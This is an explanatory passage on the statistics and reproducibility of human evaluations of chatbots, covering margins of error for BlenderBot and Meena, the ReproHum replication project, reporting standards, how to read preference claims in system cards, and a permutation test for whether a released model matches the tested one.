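In Li and colleagues' LEGOEval repeat, BlenderBot won 72% of 114 judgements against Meena on engagingness:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 114) ≈ 0.082

The interval therefore runs from about 64% to 80%. It excludes 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for BlenderBot's win. It includes Facebook's original 75%, but it would also have included 65% or 79%, so the close match between the two studies is partly due to chance.

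The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, as if each judge had read a new pair of conversations. But the study apparently reused the original logs, with about 100 conversations per chatbot, so some judges read the same conversation. If one Meena conversation was unusually dull, everyone who read it would tend to vote against Meena.

Suppose the particular conversation on each side typically shifts BlenderBot's chance of winning by 15 percentage points up or down. If judges get conversations at random, the margin on 114 judgements grows from about 8 points to about 9. More judges would reduce the variation between judges, but not the luck in which conversations exist. The second part alone gives

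margin = 1.96 × √(0.15² / 100 + 0.15² / 100) ≈ 0.042

No number of judges reading these logs could reduce the margin below about 4 points. For the same reason, adding the 114 judgements to Facebook's does not make one large sample.

### Replies from the same conversation

A similar problem affects scores for individual replies, because replies in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Meena's 700 or more labelled replies came from only 100 conversations.

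The standard correction divides the number of replies by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of replies per conversation, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the labels within a conversation are. If ρ is 0, two replies from the same conversation are no more alike than two from different conversations. If ρ is 1, all replies in a conversation get the same label, and labelling more than one of them adds nothing. With seven replies per conversation and an illustrative ρ of 0.2, the divisor is

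1 + (7 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.2

and the 700 replies count as only 700 / 2.2 ≈ 318. The next table shows what this does to the margin on a score of 80%:

| ρ | 700 replies count as | Margin on a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 3.0 points |
| 0.05 | 538 | 3.4 points |
| 0.2 | 318 | 4.4 points |
| 0.5 | 175 | 5.9 points |
| 1 | 100 | 7.8 points |

Anyone who has the labels for each conversation can estimate ρ from them, which is a good reason for developers to publish the labels with the logs.

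The correction also helps in planning a test. Doubling the length of 100 conversations to 14 model replies each gives 1,400 replies. With ρ still at 0.2, these count as about 389 independent replies, only 71 more than before. Holding 200 conversations of the original length gives the same total, but counts as about 636. A tester who wants a precise average should therefore collect more conversations rather than longer ones, though only long ones can show whether the model gets worse as a conversation goes on.

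Google had the model, so it could check its margin more directly. Adiwardana and colleagues ran seven interactive evaluations of the basic version, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1 point. The 3.0-point and 4.4-point margins in the table correspond to standard deviations between repeats of about 1.5 and 2.2 points, so Google's scores varied less than either of these.

One possible reason is that replies in Meena's conversations were less alike than a ρ of 0.2 implies. Some conversations were also longer than the minimum, which gave Google more replies to average. SSA gives half marks to replies that make sense but are not specific, and scores with half marks vary less than yes-or-no scores. The small spread may also have been luck, since seven repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. An observed value of 1 point is compatible with a true value from about 0.6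 to 2.2. The same paper gives a spread of 3 points for DialoGPT's score, so other models' scores were not necessarily as steady.

Google drew new replies from Meena for each repeat but kept the same model, questions and research team. The 1-point spread is therefore good evidence that Google would have got nearly the same score on an eighth attempt, but little evidence of what another laboratory would have found with its own workers and instructions.

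The human score of 86% probably has a larger margin of error than it appears to, because only 21 volunteers held the 100 conversations. If each conversation had the minimum of 14 turns, the raters labelled 1,400 human messages, or about 67 per volunteer. Even if messages from the same person were only slightly alike, with a ρ of 0.05, the divisor would be about 4.3 and the messages would count as about 325 independent ones. The margin would then be about 3.8 points instead of 1.8. Corrections of this size don't matter for Meena's 23-point lead over Cleverbot, but they could affect how we read its 7-point gap with people.

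### How often can anyone repeat a human evaluation?

Google's omissions were ordinary for the field. ReproHum, a project with researchers from more than 20 institutions, set out to repeat published studies in which people had judged the output of language software. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how the plan fell apart:

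1. They found 177 papers from 2018 to 2022, in two leading publications on language technology, that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants".
2. They removed papers that reported no suitable evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 to repeat. This left 116.
3. Fewer than 5% of these contained enough public information for someone to repeat the evaluation. The number of participants was unclear in 59 of the papers, and the type of participant in 37.
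4. They wrote to the researchers responsible for all 116 papers and got replies for 39%. Many who replied could not help, most often because they had been graduate students, had since moved on and had not kept the files. Some who worked for companies could not share the information for business reasons.
5. After several rounds of questions, they had complete information on 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116. Only one of the 20 experiments was about dialogue.
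6. They chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five.

The flaws included reporting mistakes, errors in the code and researchers intervening by hand during experiments. To protect reputations, ReproHum did not name the papers. It gave up comparing new results with the original ones and decided to correct and standardise each experiment, run it twice and compare the two new results.

A smaller sample of other papers also gave a figure of 5%. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) drew 20 papers at random from a set of 631. They found both the judged texts and the form participants had filled in for only one paper. With so few papers, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.1% to 25%. The 20 papers reported 26 experiments, and made clear what instructions participants had received for only three of them. With help from the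 original researchers, the estimated share of repeatable evaluations rises to about 20%.

Repeating an evaluation often gives a different answer. The same paper collected results from earlier attempts and measured how much the scores changed using a coefficient of variation. This is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. It was about 6 for a simple choice between two categories, but between 12 and 40 for most other tasks, and 72 for one. Every repeat that ranked several systems produced a different order from the original on at least one of the qualities it measured. BlenderBot's scores of 75% and 72% against Meena have a coefficient of only about 3 or 4. The figures may not be directly comparable, because the BlenderBot repeat probably replaced only the judges, while many of ReproHum's examples differed in more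 than that.

More recent findings are broadly similar. In ReproHum's second phase, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (*ReproHum #0927-03*) tried to repeat a comparison of how fluently several systems continued a text. They had limited information about the original study, could not use the same pool of participants and did not have the individual answers. They could not reproduce the result, and their participants were more inclined to prefer one of the replies. The two studies differed in so many ways that it is impossible to tell whether the original result was wrong.

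The best counterexample in dialogue is still the study by Ji and colleagues, in which two rounds of live conversations ranked ten chatbots almost identically. They also published their data and code. But the same team ran both rounds on the same website with the same instructions, which is the easiest kind of repeat. A ranking that has passed even this test deserves more trust, though it could well change if another team repeated the study.

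### Reporting standards

ReproHum's researchers recommend the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a standard form that Shimorina and Belz published in 2022. Its questions include how many outputs people judged for each system, how many people judged each output, which answers they could choose from, and whether they judged each output by itself or in relation to something else. For Google's static evaluation of Meena, the answers would be 1,477 replies, five raters per reply, yes or no, and in relation to the preceding conversation. Researchers can fill in the form quickly while the experiment is running, but they may be unable to recover the information years later.

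Forms don't prevent errors in the experiment itself. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) recommends that researchers register their plans in advance, test their code, run a small pilot and correct mistakes found after publication. Registration would also settle one of the questions about Meena, because the registered plan would name the people who were to hold the conversations.

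Others have also proposed standard formats, including *EvalCards* (2025). But *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a large review of how researchers report human judgements of generated text, finds that researchers have adopted such frameworks without fully solving the underlying problems. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines how papers from 2018 to 2025 reported on the people who labelled their data. Both reviews appeared in June 2026, so researchers were still documenting the problem three years after ReproHum's first results.

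Reports on closed models need additional information. Michaelov and colleagues offer a checklist for researchers, reviewers and readers, and ask researchers to report at least the model's approximate version and the date they used it. These details don't allow anyone to repeat the test, but readers can use them to judge when not to expect the same behaviour. In 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of only one relevant policy at any research publication, under which reviewers in language technology should not demand comparisons with closed models. This rule is sensible for researchers who can't afford or obtain access, but it doesn't improve the comparisons that companies publish.

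A journal can refuse a paper that lacks this information, but a company can publish its own system card without an editor's approval, so readers have to check for the information themselves.

### Reading a preference claim in a system card

System cards now run to hundreds of pages, but a claim about conversation may take up a single sentence. Suppose a 2026 card included the sentence "Human raters preferred the new model's replies to those of its predecessor in 58% of 500 comparisons." This invented example has enough detail to apply the same checks.

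**Materials.** The reader should look for the conversations, the question raters answered, and the hidden instructions given to each model. If the model card gives only a percentage, nobody can repeat or reinterpret the test.

A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor may have tuned new instructions for the new model but run the predecessor with old ones. It also helps to know the average length of each model's replies, because people comparing replies side by side often choose the longer one.

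Raters who are employees, paid online workers or regular customers may prefer different things. Regular customers chose to use the older model, so they may be used to its style.

Developers sometimes leave **ties** out of a reported win rate. Suppose raters made 1,000 comparisons and declared 500 of them ties, and the new model won 290 and lost 210. It was preferred in 58% of the comparisons that had a winner, but in only 29% of all comparisons. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much less impressive.

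With 500 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for the new model's win rate is about 54% to 62%. But if 25 raters made 20 comparisons each, each rater's answers would partly reflect that rater's tastes and so be correlated. If that correlation (ρ) is 0.1, the 500 comparisons count as about 172 independent ones, which is 500 divided by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The interval widens to about 51% to 65%, so the new model may be only slightly better.

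If the developer had tried ten equally good variants and reported the best, luck would account for about 3 of the 8 points above an even split, even if the comparisons were independent.

Even if the card included good answers to all of these questions, the result would show only that these raters liked the new model's replies somewhat more often than the old one's.

### Rerunning the claim after release

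The last check has to wait until outsiders can use the model. They can then repeat the developer's test, but they also need to know whether they have the same model the developer tested. The model's name alone doesn't establish this. Michaelov and colleagues counted three versions of GPT-4o, and the default version can change with each update. They add that replies can also depend on the numerical precision, hardware and software a company uses to run a model, and that companies rarely disclose these details.

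Some services also adapt to the user based on past conversations. A tester should use a new account for each conversation, or turn this feature off, to avoid repeating Google's mistake with XiaoIce's shared account.

If the developer has published replies from the tested model, a statistical test can compare them with replies from the released one. A single different reply proves nothing, because most services choose words partly at random and do not let users turn the randomness off completely. The tester therefore has to compare many replies:

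1. The tester collects, for example, ten replies from the original test to each of 100 openings, and has the released model reply ten times to each of the same openings.
2. A program calculates how similar the replies to each opening are, for example by the share of words they have in common. It averages the similarity of the old replies to each other, of the new replies to each other, and of the old replies to the new ones.
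3. It combines the three averages into a distance:

   distance = (old with old) + (new with new) − 2 × (old with new)

4. It mixes the 20 replies to each opening, deals them at random into two groups of ten and calculates the distance again. It does this 1,000 times.

If both sets of replies come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to 0. Suppose the old replies have an average similarity of 0.40 to each other, the new replies 0.42 to each other, and the old replies 0.31 to the new ones. The distance is then 0.40 + 0.42 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.20. If only four of the 1,000 random deals produce a distance at least that large, something has probably changed. The distance is the square of what statisticians call the maximum mean discrepancy, and they call the mixing and dealing a permutation test.

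Ordinary conversation logs are less convenient because they contain only one reply at each point. A tester can give the released model the same conversation up to each reply, collect one new reply there, and then compare the full set of new replies with the logged ones on features such as length or the use of stock phrases. This would easily have exposed a change in BlenderBot's minimum reply length, which raised the average from about 10 tokens to 21, but it could miss a change in how often the model got facts wrong.

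A significant difference shows that the system has changed, but not what changed. The developer may have altered the weights, the hidden instructions, a filter or the settings that control randomness. With enough replies, the test will also detect changes too small for any user to notice. With few replies, it can miss an important change, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the system is the same. A tester can check the test's sensitivity by first trying it on two public models known to differ slightly.

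For these reasons, the tester should also rerun the original claim. Suppose that the developer's test had 100 conversations with seven replies each, and that outsiders repeat it at the same size. If both scores are near 80% and ρ is 0.2, the margin on the difference between them is

√(4.4² + 4.4²) ≈ 6.2 points

A fall from 80% to 75% could then easily be due to chance. More conversations with the released model would help only up to a point, because the original score would still have a margin of error of 4.4 points. To measure the difference to within 3 points, the tester would need about 430 conversations with each version. The developer therefore has to make the original test large enough for others to check its result later.

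If the score holds up, the claim is sound for the model people can now use, even if the identity test finds a change. If the score is clearly lower, there are at least three explanations: the original result was too high, the outsiders ran the test differently, or the developer changed the model. Outsiders can tell these explanations apart only if they can run the old version alongside the new one, so a developer who expects others to believe its score should keep the tested version available for some months after launch.
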